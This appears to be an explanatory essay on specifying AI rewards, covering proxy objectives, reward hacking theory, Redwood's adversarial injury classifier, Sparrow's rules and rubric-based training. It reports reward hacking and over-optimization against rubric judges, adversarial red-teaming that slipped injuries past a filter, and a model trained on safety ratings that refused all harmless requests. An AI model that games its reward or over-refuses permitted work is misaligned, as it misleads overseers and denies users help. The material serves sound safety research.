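At first the robot does what its owner would want, and anyone who watched only the first two rounds of spending would conclude that the score works well. The best outcome is the even split, but nothing in the score makes the robot stop there. If the bank refuses an overdraft, the robot stops when the savings run out, and its owner is as well off as when she started. If the bank lends without limit, the robot keeps spending and her losses grow indefinitely.

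Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the score covers only two of these. Whichever two they choose, optimizing the score eventually makes total value lower than at the start. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result from a real training run on medical consultations. The rubric score improved and coverage rose by 5 points, but appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level.

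### Limiting impact and updating the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything its score leaves out. Any gain in the score is then a gain in total value. But people can't list everything they care about, so the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The rule can also make the robot useless. The household robot could never clean, because all cleaning costs money and the rule would forbid it from spending any.

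The second remedy is to update the score regularly. At each review, the person works out which attributes would currently add the most value per unit of resources and builds the new score from those. At the start of the example, another unit of cleanliness is worth far more than another unit of savings, so the owner is right to ask for cleaning. When cleanliness and savings are both at 2, another unit of either is worth the same, and she should switch the robot off.

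This guarantees an improvement only if the robot changes the world little between reviews and wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from one attribute goes into another. If the robot could destroy savings for a negligible gain in cleanliness, the only safe choice would be never to switch it on.

Combining the remedies works best in theory. At each review, the person builds a score from the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, and the robot leaves all the others unchanged. Repeating this leads to the best possible state, but it requires the assumptions of both remedies.

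A third option is to limit what the system can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that score outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is useless but safe, because serious damage takes competence, while a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe. Preventing the catastrophe through the objective alone would take an impractical amount of information about what people want, but the right limit on capability prevents it and still produces valuable results. The paper also notes that most of the cases in earlier research have been benign.

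### Scores that can't be gamed

We might hope to find an incomplete score that is safe however hard a system pursues it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if some policy does better than another on the proxy but worse on the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its score can never lower the true one.

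"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The owner would prefer the two clean rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To raise its score, the robot must clean at least one more of the rooms that count, and the most the owner can lose in exchange is a clean kitchen, which is worth no more.

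This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 40% of the time, scores higher on the proxy than one that always cleans only the kitchen (0.4 versus 0), even though its true value is lower (0.4 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards treats all policies alike. The same is true if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed. If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the criterion we have in mind is one.

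They conclude that a reward for a narrow task, treated as a proxy for someone's broader values, will always be hackable. By their definition, a dishwashing reward is hackable because a robot could solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, though training on dishes is unlikely to produce such a robot. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from other researchers, which counts a proxy as hackable only if fully optimising it gives a worse result than some reference policy. By that definition, the birthday-card reward is not hackable if the fully trained program's cards are at least as good overall as the original program's.

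### When a narrow criterion is safe to optimise

The theorem about missing attributes depends on assumptions that may not hold for a small, bounded task. The most important assumption concerns the floors. A program that only writes cards can't affect its owner's savings or her health. Its worst possible output is a horrible card, which does little harm if she reads it before posting it.

Warmth, honesty and brevity also share the limited space on the card, so a program that pursues only warmth may well sacrifice the other two. But it can't take anything from outside the card to make the message warmer.

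The theorem also assumes that more of the measured quality always raises the score, and that the robot continues until the score can go no higher. Some criteria have a natural end. Once a simulated robot has flipped and landed upright, it has little more to gain. For other criteria, a developer can cap the score, stop optimizing early or use a KL penalty. If the household robot's score stopped rising at a cleanliness of 2, it would gain nothing by spending the rest of the savings.

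These limits make an incomplete criterion tolerable, but they don't correct a learned score that copies the criterion poorly. Even in a text as short as a birthday card, the program can write gibberish that scores well, so the owner still needs to read what it writes and keep adding new comparisons.

The safety comes as much from how little the program can do as from how simple the criterion is. Suppose the owner likes the cards and lets the program send flowers too, charged to her account. The criterion is still warmth, and the reward model may be as accurate as before. But the program can now spend her money to raise its warmth score, and she can lose as much as her credit limit allows.

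## Making one simple criterion hold almost without exception

The birthday-card program can do little harm while its owner reads every card before posting it. Suppose she tires of this and lets the program post a thousand cards a year on its own. If one card in a thousand is cruel, the average card is about as warm as ever, but the chance that at least one cruel card goes out during the year is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

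Training for a high average score does little to prevent this. One cruel card in a thousand hardly changes the average, and the training examples may not include any. Such rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If someone checks $n$ randomly chosen cards and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, she would have to read about 300,000 cards without finding a failure.

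Simple criteria are useful for studying this gap because people can check many examples and mostly agree on what counts as a failure.

### A story in which nobody gets hurt

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to make one such criterion hold almost without exception. They built a system to read three sentences of a story and add another in which nobody gets hurt. A sentence failed if it described or implied a new physical injury to a person or animal, or made an existing injury worse. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but the team wanted a task on which non-experts could recognise failures and small models could perform acceptably, so that they could push reliability to a level that researchers rarely study.

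A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a classifier trained on about 166,000 labelled examples estimated the probability that each one involved an injury. The system kept drawing sentences until the classifier accepted one.

Most of the reliability came from a very cautious threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%. It therefore also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this mattered little because the language model could write another. With the original classifier, the system failed to produce an acceptable sentence within 100 attempts on only 4 of 5,000 prompts.

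To find the classifier's remaining mistakes, the team paid contractors to write passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. They then retrained the classifier on these passages, a method called *adversarial training*. The contractors wrote about 1,500 passages by hand, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce another 12,500. Contractors later made about 4,900 more by editing existing passages with a tool that highlighted words that influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

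| | No filter | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that injure someone | 2.4% | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| How often people preferred the system's sentence to an unfiltered one | 50% | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Time to find a mistake with the tool | n/a | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a mistake without it | n/a | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Ziegler and colleagues had to account for repeated draws when they estimated the filtered failure rates. If the classifier accepts only one sentence in ten for a battle scene, the system will draw about ten sentences to get one that passes, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. So they gave such prompts proportionally more weight. Each of the two classifiers missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the test set, which is too few to show any difference between them.

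Across all the versions the researchers tested, the classifiers missed four different injuries, only one of which the researchers considered clear. In another, a character tells a man he "didn't look so good" last time, which might refer to an injury or a hangover. When failures are this rare, deciding what counts as an injury is a large part of the problem.

Adversarial training doubled the time people needed to find a mistake, but it didn't measurably reduce failures on ordinary stories. The tool sped up the search about tenfold in an informal trial with one contractor, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 judging by the times in the table.

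### What the team had overstated

In September 2022, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of its original announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they had fallen well short. Random sampling and deliberate searching both still turned up failures. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher wrote a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, low enough to accept the passage.

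The classifier had also failed to learn much from the adversarial examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of the edited passages held back for validation, although most of them contained an injury. Redwood Research suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognizing signs of these particular attacks, without becoming more robust to others.

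Part of the trouble was that the contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious. They mostly wrote borderline cases as a result, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team thought they should have rewarded the most blatant failures instead, and retrained after many small batches rather than once, so that a successful trick would soon stop working.

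The team would also have changed the task. A classifier that doesn't understand a passage may miss an injury in it, and a larger model might fix this without teaching anyone much about alignment. The team preferred to study failures that require competence, such as a text generator producing vivid descriptions of injuries. A model too weak to write such a description would almost never fail, and a model that could write one should also be able to learn to avoid it.

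The team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since their own choices could explain the result. The evidence for the cautious threshold is stronger. The threshold cut ordinary failures roughly 800-fold with almost no loss in quality, on a task where harmless sentences are easy to find. But it protects much less against anyone searching for mistakes. Training a policy against the classifier would be such a search, and would risk over-optimization.

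### Keeping to clear cases

Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* presents Redwood's project as a test of whether an AI system can learn the boundaries of a category from examples. The difficulty is that many different boundaries can fit the same examples. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, someone has a kind of number in mind. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. All of these rules fit:

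| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| Any odd number | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A learner that prefers the simplest rule will choose "any odd number" and accept −1 or a number with a thousand digits, though neither is much like the four examples. A learner that accepts only the examples will never accept anything new. A *conservative concept* lies between these extremes. It is fairly simple, but it accepts as little as possible beyond the examples.

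*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposed conservative concepts as a way to give a capable system a goal. Suppose a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make screwdrivers. Tiny ones may be the cheapest to produce, and the simplest description of a screwdriver may well include them. With a conservative concept, the system would make fairly average screwdrivers.

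For the birthday cards, a conservative concept of warmth would cover only cards similar in length, content and tone to those the owner has called warm. It would exclude a four-page card full of invented memories. The KL penalty has a similar effect, but it keeps the program close to what the starting model would write rather than to what the owner has approved.

A commenter on Arbital asked whether this just means a simple classifier that avoids false positives. The reply was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. Suppose a system learns to make burritos from five examples of burritos and five of other objects, none of them poisoned. A heavy penalty for false positives won't teach it to exclude poison, because no example in the data would trigger the penalty. A conservative learner might still exclude poison, because none of the five burritos contained any.

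Conservatism also has limits. One Arbital contributor warned that a powerful optimiser could still find something dangerous inside a narrow boundary. Another doubted that the idea needs separate research and saw a strong case for leaving it to the learning algorithm. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept. They suggested one definition that includes only unambiguously positive cases, which requires the system to tell which cases are ambiguous.

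### Smiling faces and the word "happy"

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, from the company Aligned AI, tests this ability with photographs of faces. In the labelled photos, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it, and every other face has the word "SAD". The labels therefore fit two criteria equally well, and a system trained on them could learn to classify either the expression or the text. The developer might have wanted either one.

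Taylor and colleagues call the general problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. The system should notice that its examples don't settle a case, and ask a person only when necessary. One method they discuss is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and answers only when all of them agree:

| Photo | Judging by expression | Judging by text | What the learner does |
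|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | Happy | Happy | Answers "happy" |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | Sad | Sad | Answers "sad" |
| Smiling, "SAD" | Happy | Sad | Asks |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | Sad | Happy | Asks |

If the person says that the smiling face marked "SAD" is happy, the learner discards the text rule and never asks about the word again. With $k$ candidate rules, it needs at most $k - 1$ answers, because each answer eliminates at least one rule. This guarantee requires correct answers and a correct rule among the candidates. If the developer wanted to detect real happiness rather than smiles, both rules would wrongly label a forced smile under the word "HAPPY" as happy, and the learner would give that label without asking. When Taylor and colleagues wrote, efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of rules.

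People don't always spot the unwanted rule themselves. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that identified bugs on microscope slides very accurately. The researchers had prepared the slides for different types of bug on different days, and the classifier was telling the types apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) deliberately gives a smile classifier a similar misleading clue, the opacity of a watermark in the corner of the photo.

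### Finding the other rule

A neural network doesn't come with a list of candidate rules, so the system has to find them. Training several networks separately often doesn't help, because they tend to learn the same easy clue. For example, three reward models in an ensemble could all rely on the text and so give the same output for every face.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled examples. On a separate set of unlabelled examples, training also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no information about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a head could then use the same clue and reverse the answer. A person then labels the examples on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the head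 that gets the most right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photos in which waterbirds always appeared against water and land birds always against land. In the worst-performing combination of bird and background, their method was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% to 36% for three other ways of training several predictors. With 4 additional labels, it did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. It was weaker on a standard test with celebrity faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was only 55%. A rival method reached 81%, but only when the researchers tuned it using labels that identified the groups.

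How well the independence requirement works depends on how many of the unlabelled faces carry the wrong word. If half do, expression and text are independent, and training does not penalise two heads for learning the two intended rules. If only 10% do, the intended rules agree on 90% of the photos, and training pushes the heads away from those rules.

Aligned AI designed a method for this harder case and reported a score of 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled photos carried the wrong word. The score is the average of accuracy at judging expressions and accuracy at reading text. A system that learned only to read the text would score 75%, because it would always be right about the text and right about expressions half the time. Only a score above 75% therefore shows that a system has separated the two.

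The same ambiguity can affect what an agent *does*. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, an ordinary agent got it in 59.1% of levels, hardly better than the 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right.

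Their own agent collected unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels and derived two candidate goals. A person chose one of the goals after looking at one typical picture of success for each. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued the average of both goals without human input. So one human choice helped, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The method is also proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

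Pretraining seems to make it easier to choose useful queries. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) requested labels for the examples each model was least certain about. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels this way, because the selected examples, such as objects against unusual backgrounds, separated the possible tasks. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. This may partly explain why choosing queries by disagreement sometimes hurt performance in the backflip project, whose reward models had no pretraining.

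### Rules written in words

With a modern language model, the developer can avoid the ambiguity in the face photos by writing "judge the expression and ignore the text". If the developer provided the labels first, the system could ask about them in words. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes how a person faced with such examples might ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?"

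Written instructions can be ambiguous too, as the injury definition was. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence that language models represent this kind of ambiguity internally, finding strong signals of it in a small number of neurons. But a model can have these signals and still answer without asking what the person meant.

Current models apply written rules well by ordinary standards, but the available figures are far from Redwood's 0.003%. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025), GPT-5 followed written criteria to decide whether questions about data tables specified the data clearly enough. A data-science expert reviewed and corrected its labels on a sample of 148 questions, and the two agreement scores were 0.947 and 0.832. Even if the higher score is the share of matching labels, GPT-5 and the expert disagreed on about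 one question in 19. Starting from GPT-5's labels may also have made the expert more likely to agree with them.

Errors can become more common when developers train a policy against the classifier, as happened with the weak checker in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments. Neither study used a classifier built for a single rule and set to reject anything doubtful, so specialised filters may do considerably better. Showing that such a filter fails less than 0.003% of the time would take about 100,000 randomly chosen outputs with no failures, and people would have to agree on how to label the borderline ones.

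## Combining many simple criteria into a larger standard

The owner of the birthday-card program wants cards that are warm, truthful, fairly short and suited to the recipient. She could treat each quality as a simple criterion, learn a score for each, and train the program on the total. If this works for cards, it might also work for much broader standards, perhaps even something like a person's values.

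### Shared criteria, different weights

Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues formalize this idea in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They represent a value's grounding (its meaning in a particular domain) as a function that scores the options, and a person's value system as a weighted sum of those scores. Everyone shares the groundings, but each person has their own weights.

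In the paper's example, a driver can go through the city centre or take the motorway. The two values are efficiency, measured by travel time, and sustainability, measured by fuel use. Using less time and fuel is better, so the scores are negative. The first driver below comes from the paper, and the second, who cares more about time, is invented.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | First driver's total (weights 2 and 1) | Second driver's total (weights 4 and 1) |
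|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.2 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −9.6 |

Two drivers agree that the city route is faster and the motorway uses less fuel, but the first takes the motorway and the second goes through the city. The first driver gives time twice the weight of fuel, but still takes the slower route because it saves enough fuel to make up for the lost time. The weights also depend on the units. If we measured time in units half as long, the time scores would double, and the first driver would take the city route too with the same weights of 2 and 1.

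The system learns the groundings first. For each value, it receives pairs of routes, each labeled with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one route is than the other on that value alone. It fits a reward function to these numbers with the Bradley–Terry formula. Simple choices between routes would reveal their order, but computing a weighted sum also requires the sizes of the differences. If the numbers are exact and a chain of comparisons links all the routes, the learned scores can differ from the true ones only by a constant. People can't supply exact numbers, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having them rate each route on a scale and converting the ratings into numbers for each pair.

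The system then learns each driver's weights by inverse reinforcement learning. It adjusts them until a simulated driver with those weights uses each road as often as the real driver does.

The researchers tested both steps in simulation. In the first test, a firefighter in a burning high-rise must balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). The system learned the groundings from 10,000 comparisons per value and then recovered every firefighter's weights to within about 0.002. The learned value systems correctly ranked more than 99% of random pairs of action sequences.

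The second test used a map of Shanghai with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The system learned the groundings almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons per value, but it got some of the weights wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the system estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The wrong weights still led to practically the same routes, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, and they predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random routes. But they could matter if efficiency and sustainability conflicted, for instance if the driver bought an electric car that used less energy on slow roads.

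These simulated agents did follow weighted sums, and the researchers gave the system each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. The tests show that the method can find the weights if they exist, but they provide little evidence about whether people have such weights. Somebody also has to list the relevant values in advance, and people have to agree on what each one means. "Fairness" at work, for example, can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of labour.

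*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one shared grounding for a whole society and assigns each person to one of several value systems. An earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, measures how well a shared grounding fits everyone's judgements. This measure, called coherence, is 1 when the grounding matches every preference people stated.

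### Sparrow's twenty-three rules

Chatbot developers had already begun to split good behaviour into separate criteria. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. The researchers wrote 23 short rules for it, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". In each session, a participant saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then said whether it had.

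One reward model covered all the rules. Given a conversation and the text of a rule, it estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. A second reward model learned from people's choices between replies, as in ordinary RLHF. Sparrow's training reward was the sum of the preference score and the average rule score, rescaled to be comparable, plus small automatic rewards for valid and concise replies.

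Splitting "harmful" into specific rules made the judgements more consistent. When two people judged whether a conversation broke any specific rule, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the same conversations, agreement on whether the chatbot had said anything harmful was 0.37.

The specific rules also made learning easier. Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same conversations to detect whether any rule had been broken. One took the rules as input, and the other made a single prediction about safety. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the classifier with the rules gave the rule-breaking conversation the higher risk score 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

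The finished chatbot broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so. Training on preferences alone made replies more popular but increased violations, so the overall preference score could not replace the separate rule score.

Sparrow still did poorly on some rules, including those on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these, partly to protect the participants' well-being, and Sparrow could often find web pages that supported a bad answer. Many of the people who chose between replies had also never seen the rules, so they may have unknowingly rewarded violations.

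The list was also incomplete. When participants tried to elicit anything harmful, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered. But participants with a free choice seldom thought to ask for financial advice, even though the instructions listed it. Asking a broad question helps to find missing criteria, while asking about a specific criterion on the list makes people test it.

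### Yes-or-no questions for a language model

Sparrow's rules still needed human judgements. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gave most of that work to a language model at OpenAI. They divided the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. For each statement, a grader model reads the reply and gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The total reward is

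$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for a statement (or for a combination of statements, such as an ideal refusal), and $w_i$ is its weight.

To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the four were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply that complied. The researchers then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the replies correctly, which took a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. For the comparison model, annotators rated four replies to each of several thousand prompts.

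| What the model learned from | Avoided unsafe content | Answered harmless requests | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The researchers judged the replies themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Rule-based rewards clearly beat human ratings on the combined score, but their lead over helpfulness data alone is small compared with the margins of error. The combined score also weights both columns equally, but a developer who cared mainly about avoiding unsafe content would prefer the model trained on human ratings.

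The first model trained on the human data refused every harmless request in the test. The instructions called for diverse replies but didn't specify how often annotators should include a bad refusal of a harmless request, and only a third of the harmless prompts had one. The reward model therefore learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. With a written rule, the grader can penalise such a refusal directly.

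This requires a capable grader. The largest model tested averaged 94% accuracy on the human-labelled replies, the next largest 75% and the smallest 44%. Mu and colleagues also warn that the method suits behaviour people can describe in explicit rules. For an essay, they suggest writing a rule against slang and leaving overall coherence to human preferences.

### A separate rubric for every question

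Rubrics go further by giving each prompt its own criteria. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones. A second model then checked the answers. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer satisfies:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

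Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This version worked better, improving results on a medical benchmark by up to 31% compared with training on a judge's overall score without a rubric. Part of this gain may come from the fact that the benchmark, like the training, grades answers by rubric. On multiple-choice science questions, the gain was at most 7%.

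Much of the benefit also came from reference answers, which experts or stronger models had written. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward:

| What the judge used | Score on the medical benchmark |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
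| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer without a rubric therefore gave about two-thirds of the largest improvement. Generic criteria applied to every prompt, such as "response is concise", worked less well than specific ones. The weights mattered surprisingly little. In another test, the result was 38.8% without the labels that marked some criteria as more important and 37.2% with them.

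By August 2026, rubric-based training had become a standard method for tasks without checkable answers, according to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Rubrics are also useful where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

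### How the checks go wrong

The criteria in a rubric can be less simple than they look. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and three stronger judges refused it. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or had left out. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weaker of two training judges made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that have several parts into separate criteria should prevent many errors of the first kind.

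Criteria can also overlap. If three items on a rubric reward good organisation in different words, organisation counts three times. Yang and colleagues note that generic criteria also repeat across prompts, so a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn the same points on every prompt. To counter this, they ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. This works less well when criteria overlap, because if each of three near-duplicates has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. A further version therefore drops similar criteria together.

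With the largest model tested, dropping half the criteria raised a stronger judge's scores late in training by about 2 points on medical questions and 7 on scientific ones. It didn't stop over-optimization, since the score on scientific questions still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 with all the criteria.

Using many criteria does not correct a judge's biases either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, random noise, and bias towards long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for themselves. Averaging over twenty criteria reduces independent noise, but if one judge checks them all and always prefers long answers, that bias remains. *RubricArmor* (2026) is meant to repair defects in the rubric before training, which would help more with overlapping or ambiguous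 criteria than with a biased judge.

### What human labels are still for

With these methods, the owner of the birthday-card program might not need thousands of comparisons to teach it warmth. She could write "the card is warm towards the person receiving it" and ask a language model whether each draft fits. The model has learned from human writing roughly what "warm" means, so her sentence only has to identify the right concept. If she later decides that warmth shouldn't include pet names, she can add a sentence saying so, and it will apply to the next draft.

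Someone still has to check that the model applies the sentence as she intended. OpenAI used the 518 labelled replies for this. Strong judges now do well on such checks. The three that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a reference agreed with human graders about as closely as human graders agree with one another.

People also supply the expertise behind the criteria by writing rubrics or reference answers. They look for failures that nobody has listed, as Sparrow's testers did, and judge qualities that are hard to put into words. The owner may prefer another card to one that meets every criterion she has written, and comparing the two can show her what the list is missing.

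A written rule would prevent some of the mistakes people make. Some of OpenAI's annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. But a rule that specified a US number would have repeated the mistake in every reply, so somebody would have had to notice it either way.

### Where adding up scores breaks down

One difficulty is that weights change with context. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention drivers who usually care most about efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. No single set of weights describes such a driver. A system could learn different weights for different areas, but it would also have to learn where each set applies.

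The same criterion can even count in favor of a response to one request and against a response to another. A refusal is right when someone asks for help with a crime and wrong when a programmer asks how to "kill" a computer process. OpenAI's method therefore sorts requests into types and uses different rules for each. Some criteria don't apply to a conversation at all. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule about animal protection applied to a conversation about cybercrime. Its method scores each rule by the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", which is close to zero when neither answer fits.

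The value of one quality also depends on the others, but a weighted sum assumes that a fixed gain in one always counts the same. A good score on one quality can therefore always compensate for a bad score on another. One rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Of its seven criteria, one requires a safe dose, and the others cover things like the formula and the reasons for caution. With the weights used in training, an answer that met every criterion except the safe dose would still score 81%. A doctor would probably give it no credit, because a good explanation doesn't make up for a wrong dose.

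Multiplying scores makes each quality depend more on the others. When Sparrow chooses among several candidate replies, it multiplies a preference score by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule. Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of following one of 23 rules and certainly follows the rest. The geometric mean is 0.82, compared with 0.96 for an ordinary average. This is a larger penalty, but a sufficiently popular reply could still win. A rule that must never be broken needs a strict threshold, like the one in Redwood's injury filter. (How qualities affect one another inside a trained model is a further problem.)

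Some standards can't be divided into judgements of single items. Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists, a pattern nobody could detect from one conversation. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means no bias, training raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10.

### Armstrong's attempt to reconcile conflicting judgements

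The methods so far mostly assume that each person has consistent preferences. Stuart Armstrong tried to avoid that assumption in *Full toy model for preference learning*. He imagines a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into two bins. Its sloppy training has left it with many *partial preferences*, each a comparison between two situations that differ in one respect, such as whether a cube is in the right bin or on the floor. Each preference has a weight that varies with how somebody words the question.

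Armstrong's procedure merges these preferences into one utility function. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot rates the right bin 2 points above the wrong one when asked to compare them directly. When asked in two steps, it rates the right bin 1 point above the floor and the floor half a point above the wrong bin, a total difference of only 1.5. The procedure produces a difference between 1.5 and 2.

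The robot also has *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about its own preferences. One is that it should treat eggs and cubes alike, and another is that only the bins should matter. These change the weights of the ordinary preferences before they are merged. A third gives less weight to inconsistent preferences, meaning those that vary a lot with the wording.

Some of the results are strange. The robot has no preference between an egg on the conveyor belt and an egg elsewhere, so the procedure gives both categories the same average value. As a result, an egg at the start of the belt gets a positive value, although common sense suggests that the belt should never be better than neutral. Armstrong notes this oddity, which the meta-preference that only bins matter happens to remove in his example.

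The robot's answers can also change over time. Before work begins, it doesn't care whether it or a second robot does the sorting. Halfway through, it wants to have achieved at least as much as the other one. Armstrong would use the robot's meta-preferences to choose between these answers, with a default rule if it has none. Similarly, the robot's existing preferences don't determine how it should treat new objects. It could ignore a purple cube, treat it as partly red, or sort it into a new bin between the other two.

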